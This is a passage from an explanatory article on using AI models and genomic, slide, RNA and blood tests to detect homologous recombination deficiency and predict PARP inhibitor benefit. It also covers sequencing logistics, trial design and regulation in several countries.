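Experiments on breast tumors growing in mice also support this. Among 103 tumors, the RAD51 test correctly predicted the response to a PARP inhibitor in 95% of cases, compared with 71% for a genomic HRD test and 67% for mutations in repair genes. In a separate set of 20 tumors with inherited BRCA mutations, those with many RAD51 foci responded poorly, regardless of how they had regained DNA repair. The RAD51 test did much better in mice than in the Italian ovarian cancer trial, probably partly because the mouse tissue was fresh and carefully handled.

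The age of the sample also matters. Witz and colleagues point out that a reversion mutation can arise after the biopsy, in which case no test of that biopsy could find it. Sequencing the BRCA gene in a new sample can reveal a reversion, but not a change in methylation. Some resistant tumors have not regained homologous recombination. They may, for example, pump the drug out of their cells or protect newly copied DNA in another way. Both the scars and the RAD51 test could then correctly indicate HRD in a patient whom the drug will not help.

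### What training on treatment outcomes can fix

A model trained on patients' responses to treatment, as the fine-tuned version of HRD-Fuse was, avoids some of these problems. Its developers don't have to decide which tumors truly have HRD, because they label each tumor by whether it responded, regardless of any BRCA mutation or other known repair fault. The model can also learn to recognize resistance unrelated to homologous recombination, if that resistance leaves some trace in the genome. The developers can set the model's cutoff according to how patients fared instead of how well it separates tumors with and without BRCA loss.

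The model learns from the treatment patients received, which is often a combination. Suppose 100 patients take carboplatin together with paclitaxel, a taxane, and 60 respond: 30 because of the carboplatin and 30 because of the paclitaxel. The records list "response" for all 60, regardless of which drug caused it. Even a model that identified all 60 correctly would be wrong about half of them if a doctor used it to decide who should receive carboplatin alone.

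*Immunogenomic profiling determines responses to combined PARP and PD-1 inhibition* reports on ovarian cancer patients who took a PARP inhibitor together with an immunotherapy drug. BRCA mutations, the myChoice result, a panel of 84 repair genes and RAD51 foci were not significantly associated with response, but signature SBS3 was. SBS3 may have measured HRD better than the others, it may have identified tumors that were sensitive to immunotherapy, or the result may have been due to chance, since several markers were tested. The trial can't show which explanation is right because it had no group that took only one of the drugs.

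PAOLA-1 has a milder version of this problem. *Poly (ADP-ribose) polymerase inhibitor therapy and mechanisms of resistance* explains that drugs like bevacizumab deprive a tumor of oxygen, which reduces the activity of BRCA1, BRCA2 and RAD51. Bevacizumab could therefore have made HR-proficient tumors more sensitive to olaparib. The results in HR-proficient patients show no sign of this. However, the trial did not test olaparib alone, so olaparib's effect in patients with HRD might depend partly on bevacizumab.

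Earlier treatment can also bias a model. SOLO-1, PAOLA-1 and PRIMA enrolled only patients who had already done well on platinum. A model trained on these trials would have no data on tumors that platinum failed to control, and might be unreliable for those patients. A drug's benefit can also change with the number of previous treatments. In OlympiAD, olaparib made little difference to survival overall, but in a follow-up analysis of patients who had not yet had chemotherapy for metastatic disease, median survival was 22.6 months with olaparib and 14.7 with chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.51). This was a subgroup, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a model trained mostly on heavily treated patients could learn to classify tumors as resistant even though they would have responded a year earlier.

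Developers also have to choose which outcome to predict. In PRIMA, niraparib delayed progression in patients with HRD but did not extend their survival, so a model would have predicted a benefit for these patients if trained on time to progression but not if trained on survival.

The hardest part of predicting who benefits from a drug is that each patient either takes it or does not, so nobody can observe the other outcome. A model therefore has to compare similar patients who did and did not take the drug, ideally from a randomized trial, which requires far more data than predicting who will do well. PAOLA-1 had 664 patients with a clear HRD result. Even with a single yes-or-no marker, its estimate of how much HRD changed olaparib's effect on survival ranged from a modest difference to a threefold one.

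## Can AI find the defect without sequencing the whole genome?

According to *HRDPath* (Wu, Banda and colleagues, 2026), HRDetect has not entered routine clinical use because it depends on costly whole-genome sequencing. HRD-Fuse needs the same kind of data. Several research groups are therefore trying to detect HRD from microscope slides, gene activity, blood samples or much lighter sequencing.

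Most of these models are trained to reproduce the result of a genomic test. Such a model can replace the test if it is accurate enough, but it also learns the test's mistakes. A few models are trained on patients' outcomes instead, which makes it harder to tell whether they detect sensitivity to a drug or a less aggressive cancer.

### How a model learns from a microscope slide

Slides are attractive because hospitals already have them. Every patient diagnosed with ovarian cancer has tumor tissue stained and examined under a microscope (Angel, 2026, *AI predicts ovarian cancer treatment response*).

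A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process whole, so the program cuts it into square patches. An image of 100,000 by 80,000 pixels, for example, yields about 7,600 patches that are 1,024 pixels wide. The genomic test gives only one label for the whole tumor, so nobody knows which patches show signs of HRD. Giving every patch the tumor's label would be misleading, because many patches contain only fat, scar tissue or normal cells.

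Multiple instance learning solves this by making a single prediction from all the patches. In one common version, the network gives each patch an evidence score and an attention weight, much as some multiview models weight their views. This invented slide has three patches:

| Patch | Evidence for HRD | Attention weight | Evidence × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Scar tissue | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
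| Tumor cells | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The total is 1.6. If the constant b is −1, the probability of HRD is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.6) = 0.65. With equal weights, the two uninformative patches would dilute the evidence and lower the probability to 0.42.

During training, the program compares this probability with the tumor's label and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Fat appears in slides with both labels, so the adjustments it causes largely cancel out, while those caused by a pattern found mostly in tumors with HRD add up. The network can therefore learn which parts of a slide matter without anyone marking them, but it will also learn any other pattern that happens to accompany the label.

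### DeepHRD and HRDPath

DeepHRD was an early slide model for HRD. *Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence Predicts Homologous Recombination Deficiency and Platinum Response* (2024) reports that DeepHRD's developers trained it on 1,008 breast and 459 ovarian cancers from TCGA, then compared it with four molecular tests on 349 breast and 141 ovarian cancers from other collections. The model scores patches individually and relies on the five with the highest scores. Wu and colleagues list its AUROC in breast cancer as 0.77–0.85, but for ovarian cancer they found only indirect validation, based on survival.

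*Functional biomarkers complementing static BRCA/HRD testing for dynamic PARP inhibitor therapy* reports that patients on platinum whose slides DeepHRD classified as having HRD went a median of 14.4 months without progression, compared with 3.9 months for the others (hazard ratio 0.45). It also reports that in ovarian cancer, a positive result was associated with about half the death rate after platinum. These differences are large, but all the patients received platinum, so DeepHRD could be partly a prognostic marker.

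DeepHRD also gave 1.8 to 3.1 times as many positive results for HRD as molecular tests did. The review suggests that molecular tests may be missing patients who would benefit from PARP inhibitors. That is possible, but DeepHRD was trained on molecular labels, so many of the extra positives may be errors. It also agreed only weakly with other methods in Nacer and colleagues' comparison, which is another reason for caution.

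HRDPath, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed for high-grade serous ovarian cancer. It combines two networks. The first finds the most informative patches and relates the rest to them, and the second looks for patterns across neighboring patches. HRDPath also pools all of a patient's slides, which helps when parts of a tumor look different.

The team had 720 slides from 152 patients at the University of Washington. They labeled the tumors using HRDetect, with a cutoff of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.7. A tumor with a probability of 0.8 would therefore count as HR-proficient here but HR-deficient in most other studies. HRDPath learned to predict both the yes-or-no label and the underlying probability, so that it could distinguish borderline tumors from extreme ones.

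Wu and colleagues trained the model on 117 patients and tested it on 29. They reported an AUROC of 0.846, a sensitivity of 69.2% and a specificity of 93.8%. These percentages correspond to correctly classifying 9 of 13 tumors with HRD and 15 of 16 without it. The table also converts their comparison with other models into patient counts.

| Model | HRD tumors identified (of 13) | HR-proficient tumors identified (of 16) | AUROC |
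|---|---|---|---|
| HRDPath | 9 | 15 | 0.846 |
| HRDPath trained only on the yes-or-no label | 11 | 11 | 0.760 |
| DeepHRD, retrained on these patients | 10 | 12 | 0.827 |
| First network alone | 7 | 14 | 0.808 |
| Second network alone | 5 | 13 | 0.707 |

HRDPath classified 24 of the 29 patients correctly, only two more than the retrained DeepHRD. The 95% confidence interval for HRDPath's sensitivity runs from about 39% to 91%. The team also seems to have compared several versions of HRDPath on these same patients, which would tend to make the best version look more accurate than it is.

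The paper's most impressive figures are a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 100%, which HRDPath reached with at least six slides per patient. But this analysis included all 152 patients, some of whom had been used for training. More slides probably help because they reduce the effect of an unrepresentative sample, but measuring how much they help would require testing on new patients.

Wu and colleagues also used two public collections, with labels based on the HRD score. They trained a new version on 60 TCGA patients and tested it on another 21, where the AUROC was 0.847. This suggests that the design works on other data, but it doesn't show that the original model does. They then adapted the original model to each collection using one or two example slides per class and reached an AUROC of up to 0.823. One of the collections had 88 patients with HRD and only five without. A program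 that labeled everyone as having HRD would be right 95% of the time, and misclassifying one of the five patients without HRD lowers the specificity by 20 percentage points.

HRDPath was least accurate for tumors with HRD but no BRCA mutation or BRCA1 methylation. The whole Washington group included only 17 patients with such tumors, so the model had few examples to learn from. These tumors may also look different. Cell nuclei tended to be rounder in tumors with BRCA mutations than in HR-proficient tumors, while some tumors with other forms of HRD had unusually elongated nuclei, but these differences were small. A simpler model that used only measurements of cells and tissue had an AUROC of at most 0.593, so HRDPath must be using more complex patterns, which are harder for a pathologist to check.

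HRDPath's result also did not predict how long the Washington patients lived (p = 0.455). This does not rule out a link with response to PARP inhibitors, because many of the patients were treated before these drugs were widely available and the team lacked detailed treatment records. HRDPath estimates an HRDetect result, but no one has yet shown that it can guide treatment.

### Adding MRI in prostate cancer

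In *Multimodal deep learning model for predicting homologous recombination deficiency in prostate cancer*, Deng, Song and colleagues (2026) combined slides with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and clinical information. They used data from 486 TCGA patients and 210 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Like HRDPath, their model predicts HRD status, not treatment outcome.

The AUROC was 0.815 for slides, 0.833 for MRI and 0.900 for the two together. Only small subsets of patients had all the necessary data, and Deng and colleagues describe the MRI and combined results as exploratory. If the patients with both slides and MRI were easier to classify, the combined AUROC would be higher even if combining the two added nothing. A fairer comparison would test all three models on the same patients.

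### Slide models trained on outcomes

In November 2026, a team led by the University of British Columbia in Canada and the University of New South Wales in Australia reported a model that uses slides to predict how patients with ovarian cancer do on PARP inhibitors. Its training data came from more than 3,700 patients and included slides and treatment information, according to the Russian news report *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому при раке яичников помогут ингибиторы PARP* (Хусаинов, 2026). RexMolón's *IA y cáncer de ovario* names the model as COPILOT 2.0 and describes its main test, on 118 patients who had taken niraparib after chemotherapy. The model divided them into two groups that differed significantly in time to progression.

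Because all 118 patients took niraparib, the result can't show whether the drug helped one group more than the other. Xinhua's *AI could predict ovarian cancer treatment outcomes* (2026) reports that the model also predicted overall survival in large independent groups of patients. A model that recognized less aggressive tumors could produce both results. To rule this out, the researchers could apply the model to a placebo-controlled trial such as PRIMA and check whether niraparib delayed progression more in the group with the better predicted outcome.

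Angel argues that molecular tests may not capture a tumor's current sensitivity to treatment. A slide could in principle do better, since it shows not accumulated scars but the tissue as it was when the sample was taken. But like any test of an old sample, it would miss resistance that developed later.

Training on outcomes does not guarantee accuracy either. PathoRiCH, a slide model trained on responses to platinum in ovarian cancer, had an AUROC of only about 0.6 in outside groups of patients. *Histopathologic image–based deep learning classifier for predicting platinum-based treatment responses* reports that the model "barely differentiated the two groups." It also wrongly predicted a poor response for many TCGA patients, which its developers attribute to training data in which most patients had responded well.

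*Treatment-aware deep learning enables counterfactual prediction of individual benefit from PARP inhibitors* (Frenel, Heudel and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the difference between prognosis and benefit. Its model, DiaThera, estimates each patient's outcome with and without olaparib. Suppose it predicts that one patient will go 30 months without progression on olaparib and 18 on placebo, while another will go 40 months on olaparib and 38 on placebo. The second patient has the better prognosis, but the first would gain more from the drug (12 months against 2).

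The team used slides from PAOLA-1, which randomly assigned patients to receive olaparib or not. Frenel explains in *Can AI Predict Which Ovarian Cancer Patients Benefit From PARP Inhibitors?* that the motivation was that patients with the same HRD status can have very different outcomes. DiaThera seemed to associate benefit with several separate clusters of immune cells in the tumor, so it may detect something other than HRD. Frenel and colleagues say the model still needs testing on other patients, which is particularly important because estimates for individual patients are bound to be even less certain than PAOLA-1's rough estimate for HRD.

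### Gene activity

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, which laboratories can sequence more cheaply than a whole genome. IdentifiHR uses the activity of 209 genes to predict whether an ovarian cancer has HRD (Weir, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *IdentifiHR predicts homologous recombination deficiency in high-grade serous ovarian carcinoma*).

The team trained it on 288 TCGA tumors, labeled by whether their HRD score was at least 42. They began with 2,604 genes whose activity differed between the two groups and narrowed them down with an elastic net, which adds a second penalty to the lasso:

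**total error = prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of the weights' sizes) + λ₂ × (sum of the squared weights)**

The second penalty is smaller when genes that carry the same information share the weight. One gene with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, but two genes with weights of 0.5 each add only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The prediction then depends less on a noisy measurement of any one gene.

| Test group | Accuracy | Accuracy if every sample were labeled HRD |
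|---|---|---|
| 73 TCGA patients | 85% | 58% |
| 99 samples from an Australian study | 86% | 53% |
| 37 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering | 84% | 62% |

The consistency is encouraging, especially because the laboratories used different sequencing methods. In the third group, Weir and colleagues used RNA from cancer cells alone, so the model does not seem to depend on the surrounding tissue. It also outperformed three earlier gene-activity methods.

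IdentifiHR probably detects past DNA damage rather than a tumor's current ability to repair DNA, which gene activity could in theory show. Many of the model's genes lie in regions that tumors with HRD tend to gain or lose. A cell with three copies of a gene often makes more of its RNA than a cell with two, so the model can detect copy-number scars indirectly. Those extra copies would remain even after a reversion mutation restored DNA repair. Training also steers the model toward these scars, because its labels are based on the HRD score, which measures past damage.

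### Blood and low-depth sequencing

A blood test would spare patients a biopsy and would be easier to repeat during treatment. But most of the loose DNA in blood comes from healthy cells. If 1% of it comes from the tumor, a mutation on one of two gene copies appears in about 0.5% of the DNA at that position. At a sequencing depth of 30, an average of 0.15 reads would show the mutation, so sequencing would miss it about 86% of the time.

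Searching the whole genome gives many more chances to find evidence of the defect. If a tumor has 400 microhomology deletions, the same sequencing should pick up at least one read from about 56 of them. A program could then look for an excess of these deletions, although it would have to separate them from sequencing errors.

*DirectHRD Enables Sensitive Scar-Based Classification of Homologous Recombination Deficiency (HRD)* presents DirectHRD, a classifier that detects HRD from blood samples. Its developers tested it on 90 samples from patients with breast, ovarian, prostate or pancreatic cancer. It had an AUROC of 0.87 and could detect HRD when only 1% of the DNA came from the tumor, a tenfold improvement over earlier methods. The study averaged fewer than 25 samples per cancer type, too few to show whether DirectHRD works equally well in all four. DirectHRD avoids a biopsy but still requires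 whole-genome sequencing. Because it looks for scars rather than outcomes, repeated blood tests would not necessarily show that a tumor had regained homologous recombination.

Low-depth sequencing reads the genome fewer times. At a depth of 1, each position is read about once, which is too little to identify most small mutations. But a program can still count the reads in large windows. With reads of 150 letters, a one-megabase window would contain about 6,700 reads. If half the cells in a sample are tumor cells that have lost one copy of this region, the count falls to about 5,000. Random variation is only around 80 reads, so the loss is obvious.

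GIInger applies deep learning to such data. Pozzorini and Xu (2023) designed it to fit into ordinary BRCA testing, so that a laboratory could look for BRCA mutations and large-scale damage in one procedure (*GIInger predicts homologous recombination deficiency and patient response to PARPi treatment*). This is a practical compromise, because the laboratory sequences deeply only where small mutations matter most.

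Some of the damage doesn't show up in read counts alone, however. In the invented chromosome used earlier to calculate the HRD score, the middle segment has two copies from the mother and none from the father. It would have the same read count as a normal segment, so neither the loss of heterozygosity nor the boundary at 40 megabases would be visible. This probably matters in practice, since adding parent-specific copy numbers greatly improved Zhu and colleagues' model.

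Targeted panels have the opposite problem, because they read selected genes deeply but cover very little of the genome. If a tumor has 10,000 substitutions spread evenly over 3,000 megabases, a panel covering 1.5 megabases would contain about five of them. Weir and colleagues note that SigMA can search panel data for SBS3, but with so few mutations its results are bound to be less certain than those from a whole genome.

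### Learning the tumor's subtype instead of HRD

Slides and gene activity reflect much more than a tumor's DNA repair. A model could therefore appear to detect HRD by recognizing triple-negative breast cancers, in which HRD is common. The gene-activity classifier TS228 may have partly relied on recognizing basal tumors in the same way.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 breast cancers are triple-negative, and 90 of those have HRD. Among the other 850, 68 have HRD. A model that labeled every triple-negative tumor as having HRD, and no others, would have a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 93%. For a model that gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the two, or 0.75. That is slightly below the lowest AUROC for DeepHRD in breast cancer, yet the model would not measure anything about DNA repair and would be useless for choosing among patients with triple-negative disease.

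There is no proof that DeepHRD works this way, but it could. The features behind its predictions include dead tissue, dense inflammation and large numbers of macrophages (a type of immune cell), all of which can occur in aggressive tumors for reasons unrelated to HRD. The simplest check is to test a model within one subtype, as Nacer and colleagues did with TS228.

HRDPath and IdentifiHR are less prone to this problem because their developers focused on a single type of ovarian cancer. They could still learn to detect the effects of BRCA loss rather than HRD in general, which would be consistent with HRDPath's lower accuracy in tumors without BRCA changes.

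A slide model can also learn differences between hospitals. If one hospital stains its slides darker and treats more patients with HRD, dark staining will seem to indicate HRD. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by standardizing each slide's colors. For red, green and blue, they subtracted the color's average value and divided by its standard deviation. This improved HRDPath's performance on outside slides, but it can't remove differences in how hospitals cut or preserve the tissue.

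### Choosing whom to sequence

A model that is not accurate enough to guide drug choice may still help decide which tumors to sequence. Deng and colleagues propose this use for their prostate model, and *Artificial intelligence in ovarian cancer prevention and control* recommends using slide models to complement validated HRD tests, not replace them.

The potential savings are largest where HRD is uncommon. If 600 of 10,000 tumors had HRD, a hypothetical slide model with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity would flag 540 tumors with HRD and 3,760 HR-proficient tumors for whole-genome sequencing, or 43% of the total. Of the sequenced tumors, 13% would have HRD, compared with 6% of all tumors. If the genomic classifier had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, this prescreening would raise its positive predictive value from 74% to 87%, provided that the two models' errors were unrelated.

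However, the combined procedure would find only 486 of the 600 tumors with HRD, compared with 540 if every tumor were sequenced. The trade-off is much worse in ovarian cancer, where about half of tumors have HRD. At HRDPath's measured sensitivity, prescreening would exclude 4 of every 13 patients with HRD from sequencing. A lower cutoff would catch more of them, but Wu and colleagues found that reaching very high sensitivity substantially reduced specificity, so the hospital would still sequence most patients.

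The patients wrongly excluded would also tend to be those for whom a genome-wide test adds most to a BRCA test, because HRDPath most often misses tumors with HRD and no BRCA changes. When sequencing capacity is short, it would be safer to use the slide result to decide who gets tested first and still sequence the others later.

Prescreening is also least developed for the cancers in which it might help HRD-Fuse most. The models described here cover breast, ovarian, prostate and pancreatic cancer, in which HRD is relatively well studied. For a cancer in which 1% of tumors have HRD, researchers would have to sequence about 10,000 tumors to find 100 examples for building a slide model.

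## What must happen before hospitals can use such a model?

To use HRD-Fuse, a hospital would first have to sequence the whole genome of each patient's tumor, but many tumor samples are not good enough for that.

### From biopsy to mutation list

The Netherlands Cancer Institute made tumor WGS part of routine care in 2021. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* (van Putten, Snaebjornsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experience, which shows where samples fail. Over about two years, doctors took 978 samples for sequencing.

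| Outcome | Samples |
|---|---|
| No tumor cells in the slice examined | 90 |
| Less than 20% tumor cells under the microscope | 38 |
| Less than 15% tumor cells according to the sequencing | 39 |
| Too little DNA (under 50 nanograms) | 14 |
| DNA quality too poor | 4 |
| Successful report | 793 |

The institute reports a success rate of 89%, but the rate falls to 81% when the 90 samples without tumor cells are included. Most failures came from a shortage of tumor cells, even though pathologists had marked the areas richest in tumor and technicians had cut away much of the rest. Samples of loose cells, such as those drawn through a fine needle, succeeded only 57% of the time.

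The institute froze its samples, but most hospitals preserve tissue in formalin, which breaks DNA into short pieces and causes some letters to be misread, especially C as T. Suppose a tumor has 8,000 real substitutions, of which 1,000 (12.5%) are C to G. If formalin damage adds 8,000 false C-to-T changes, the C-to-G share falls to 6.25%. A classifier trained on frozen tissue could misclassify such a tumor.

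*Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that whole genome sequencing of preserved tissue can find mutations that matter for treatment. *Utility of Germline, Somatic and ctDNA Testing in Adults With Cancer* puts the success rate of tumor sequencing at about 80–90% for both frozen and preserved samples, where success means that the laboratory obtained usable sequence. But an HRD classifier depends on thousands of mutations across the genome, so its developers would have to test it separately on preserved tissue, ideally by comparing frozen and preserved pieces of the same tumors.

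Sequencing depth has to match too. The Dutch laboratory reads tumor DNA about 90 times on average and DNA from the patient's blood about 30 times. It uses the blood DNA to subtract inherited variants, leaving the mutations that arose in the tumor. When depth is lower or the sample contains fewer tumor cells, the software finds fewer of these mutations. In Nacer and colleagues' comparison, CHORD could not classify many such samples.

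The last step before classification is variant calling, in which software compares the tumor and blood sequences and lists the differences. CHORD's results have changed when researchers switched variant callers, and HRD-Fuse could be affected more because laboratories often use a separate program for each class of mutation. A hospital would need to use the same programs and settings as the developers, or show that its own give the same results. It would also have to rerun stored samples after every software update. NUS has not said which tissue type, sequencing depth or variant-calling software HRD-Fuse requires.

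### Where tumor WGS is routine, and what it costs

*Routine whole genome sequencing-based cancer diagnostics for precision medicine and research* (Cuppen, 2025) lists national cancer genomics programs in the UK, France, Denmark, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Access within these countries is uneven. Dutch insurers pay for whole genome sequencing (WGS) only in some cancers, including non-small cell lung cancer and cancers of unknown origin. The UK's National Health Service offers it for many cancers, but hospitals have had to freeze samples quickly, and not all have the facilities. CUH's *Addenbrooke’s innovation expands access to advanced genome testing for cancer patients nationally* describes a newly accredited service that could allow up to three times more patients to benefit. The Royal College of Pathologists (2026) cautions that WGS may still not suit many tumor types, urgent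 cases or small samples.

Altbürger and colleagues calculated the cost of combined WGS and RNA sequencing at a German hospital. RNA sequencing accounts for only a small part of the total. The realistic figures include backup equipment and cover for staff who are ill or on vacation.

| Patients per year | Ideal conditions | Realistic conditions | Realistic, with 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | €5,273 | €7,611 | €9,134 |
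| 2,000 | €3,455 | €3,860 | €4,632 |

These are costs per patient, without tax or the time doctors spend discussing the result. The largest single item is the flow cell, the disposable glass slide on which the machine reads DNA, at €2,060 per patient. Several patients share one, and how many depends on the depth:

**tumor depth + blood depth = efficiency × letters read ÷ (patients × genome size)**

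The largest flow cell in the study reads about 7.8 trillion letters. With preserved tissue, the Heidelberg laboratory found that 44% of those letters added to the depth. Because the genome has about 3.3 billion letters, one flow cell provides a total depth of about 1,040 to divide among patients. At depths of 100 for the tumor and 30 for the blood, that is enough for eight patients. Raising the tumor depth to 250, which helps when a sample contains few tumor cells, reduces that number to three. Altbürger and colleagues estimate that this would increase the total cost by 29% to 86%.

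A hospital is unlikely to pay this much for an HRD result alone. Van Putten and colleagues estimated what a 523-gene panel would have found in 723 of the Dutch patients. In seven of them (about 1%), WGS revealed HRD without a mutation in a known repair gene, and the panel would have found nothing to guide treatment. But if a hospital already uses WGS for other reasons, running another classifier on the data should add little cost.

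Speed varies more than cost. The Dutch laboratory took a median of six working days from receiving a sample to reporting the result, down from 11 in an earlier study. That is faster than the approved HRD tests from Myriad and Foundation Medicine, which take 18 days according to Witz and colleagues. But WGS for childhood cancer takes four to six weeks on average in the UK, according to *Rapid Whole Genome Sequencing Enhances Pediatric Cancer Diagnosis*, although it took three days in that small study.

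A six-week wait would matter little for a PARP inhibitor used as maintenance, because several months of platinum chemotherapy come first. But it could be too long for a patient who needs to start chemotherapy now and whose doctor is deciding whether to use platinum.

### The position in Singapore

Singapore is investing heavily in genomics, but mostly not in the tumor data HRD-Fuse needs. Illumina (2026) announced in November that it would sequence the whole genomes of about 450,000 residents, including patients with a wide range of conditions. The study is aimed at prevention, genetic screening and understanding disease, so it will probably read mainly inherited DNA. Singapore also began subsidizing gene tests for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer on 1 December 2026. They cost about S$1,000 before subsidies of up to 70% (Ng, 2026, *Subsidised genetic testing for hereditary breast and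 ovarian cancer starts Dec 1*). These tests can find an inherited BRCA mutation but not DNA scars in a tumor.

Medical Channel Asia's *Singapore Launches DMOC@Biopolis, Innovative Centre for Molecular Testing* describes a tumor gene panel at a public hospital with results in eight working days. A newer project has S$6 million and three years to develop a broader test for use in patients. According to A*STAR's *Lucence, DxD Hub and NCCS Launch S$6M Research Collaboration* (2026), that test will sequence exomes and RNA, so it would not produce the whole-genome data that HRD-Fuse uses. A hospital adopting the model might therefore also have to set up whole-genome sequencing for tumors.

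### Patients who differ from the training data

NUS has not reported the ancestry of the patients whose tumors were used to train HRD-Fuse. Large public collections of cancer genomes come mainly from people of European descent. Pitt's group has studied Nigerian breast cancers, but that does not show whether the training data included such tumors.

The scars may differ little between populations, since everyone has the same repair machinery. Inherited variants are a more likely source of error. A person has roughly 4 to 5 million differences from the standard reference genome, while a tumor might have 10,000 mutations of its own. If a laboratory has no blood sample, it has to remove the inherited variants by looking them up in a database. If a patient has 4 million variants, a database that covers 99.9% of them leaves 4,000 in the list of tumor mutations, but one that covers 99.5% leaves 20,000,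 twice the number of real mutations. Coverage tends to be worst for populations that researchers have studied least. Sequencing the patient's blood avoids most of this problem.

Populations can also differ in how common each cancer subtype is and in which faults cause HRD, so a model's training data may include too few examples of a cause that is common elsewhere. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each ancestry group would test for this directly. A study in Singapore would provide evidence mainly about patients of Chinese, Malay and Indian descent, who are often poorly represented in Western data, but little about patients of African descent.

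### Testing the model on new patients

NUS says the team is exploring prospective clinical validation with doctors at local hospitals, which would mean enrolling patients and collecting their results from then on instead of analyzing old records. NUS doesn't say that a study has begun, how large it would be or which cancers it would include.

Before such a study starts, the team should finalize the model, its cutoff, the variant-calling software and the rules for rejecting samples. Otherwise, the researchers could try several cutoffs and report the one that happened to fit these patients best. HRD testing has no agreed cutoff, and CAP TODAY's *Clues, questions in HR deficiency testing* (2026) notes that even the key clinical trials used different cutoffs.

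The study should also count patients whose samples produce no result. If a classifier has 90% sensitivity but only 81% of samples produce a result, as at the Dutch institute, it will find about 73% of the patients with HRD. The hospital could first run HRD-Fuse alongside normal care without showing doctors the results. This would reveal how often it fails, how long it takes and how well it predicts response, at no risk to patients.

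Researchers could get part of the answer faster by testing stored samples from finished trials. PAOLA-1, for example, randomly assigned olaparib to patients with and without HRD, so researchers could check whether olaparib helped patients with a positive HRD-Fuse result more than the others. They would have to write down their analysis plan before running the model. The practical obstacle is that trials usually store tissue in formalin.

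Neither approach shows that patients do better when doctors act on the result. Ordinary hospital records are a poor substitute for a trial. In the Dutch data, patients who received a treatment matched to their WGS result lived a median of 405 days, compared with 309 for those who had a treatable finding but did not receive the matching drug. But some patients in the second group received no drugs, perhaps because they were too ill. The matched group's median survival was 11% longer than that of patients in the second group who received other drugs, a difference that could be due to chance.

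### A trial that would settle the question

When doctors could reasonably choose either platinum or another chemotherapy for an advanced cancer, the most direct trial would randomly assign patients to usual care or to treatment guided by HRD-Fuse. If using HRD-Fuse changed the treatment of 10% of patients, it might raise the share of them alive without progression after a year from 30% to 50%. Across all patients, the share would then be only 32% in the guided group, compared with 30% under usual care, because the other 90% would receive the same treatment either way.

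The number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

**n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who do well in the two groups, and the factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares are 30% and 32%, n is about 8,400 per group, so the trial would need about 16,800 patients.

The team could run a far more efficient trial by sequencing every tumor first and randomizing only patients whose tumors have HRD according to HRD-Fuse but not the standard test. Half would receive platinum and half the other chemotherapy. The comparison would then be between 30% and 50%, and n would fall to about 90 per group. If these patients again make up 10% of the total, the team would need WGS results from about 1,800 tumors to find 180 of them.

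However, platinum might be the better drug for everyone with this cancer, with or without HRD. To rule that out, the trial would also have to randomize patients who are negative on both tests. If platinum gives the 20-point gain only to patients with a positive HRD-Fuse result, the trial would need about 173 people in each of four groups to show that the benefit differs between the two kinds of patients. Half of these 692 people must come from the disputed 10%, so about 3,460 tumors would have to be sequenced. At €3,860 each, sequencing would cost around €13 million before any treatment.

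In cancers where only 1% of patients have a disputed result, the team would need ten times as many tumors. A realistic trial would have to combine several rare cancers, and it could then fail to show that the drug works in only some of them.

The same design would work for PARP inhibitors. Patients whose cancer had responded to platinum would receive either a PARP inhibitor or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors would know which. The trial should run long enough to measure survival, since niraparib delayed progression in PRIMA without helping patients live longer.

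### How regulators approve a companion diagnostic

In the United States, the FDA reviews a companion diagnostic together with its drug, and has traditionally used premarket approval, its most demanding route for medical devices. The manufacturer must show that the test gives repeatable results and that the patients it selects benefit from the drug. If the drug's trial used a different test, the manufacturer can run the new one on stored samples from that trial and check that the drug works just as well in the patients the new test selects. This is possible for the extra patients HRD-Fuse identifies only if the trial enrolled patients who tested negative on the older test, as PAOLA-1 did.

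US laboratories can also sell tests they develop and run themselves. The FDA issued a rule to regulate these tests as devices, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025. Witz and colleagues describe an HRD test of this kind from Tempus Labs. The test has no FDA approval. It uses separate cutoffs for breast and ovarian cancer, and gene activity for other cancer types.

The EU's 2017 regulation on laboratory tests places companion diagnostics in Class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. An independent organization called a notified body assesses the test and must consult a medicines regulator about whether the test suits the drug.

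Singapore also has four classes and puts tests that select patients for a therapy in Class C, according to the Health Sciences Authority's *Guidance on the Risk Classification of In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* (2023). Software that analyzes results but is not built into a testing machine gets its own classification, so HRD-Fuse could be a Class C device even if the hospital's sequencing equipment was already registered.

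A hospital laboratory in Singapore may be able to avoid registration by developing the test itself. The Health Sciences Authority's *Regulatory Guidelines for Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2023) exempt such tests from product evaluation, but the laboratory must validate the test and keep a file on its accuracy and clinical usefulness. The exemption ends if the laboratory supplies the test to anyone else. It may not fit HRD-Fuse well, because university researchers, rather than a licensed clinical laboratory, created the model.

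The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that Singapore has proposed another exemption, which would free AI medical software from licensing and registration if selected public healthcare bodies develop it for use in public healthcare. Feedback on the proposal was generally positive. It is unclear whether a university model developed with a public hospital would qualify.

#### Rules for AI software

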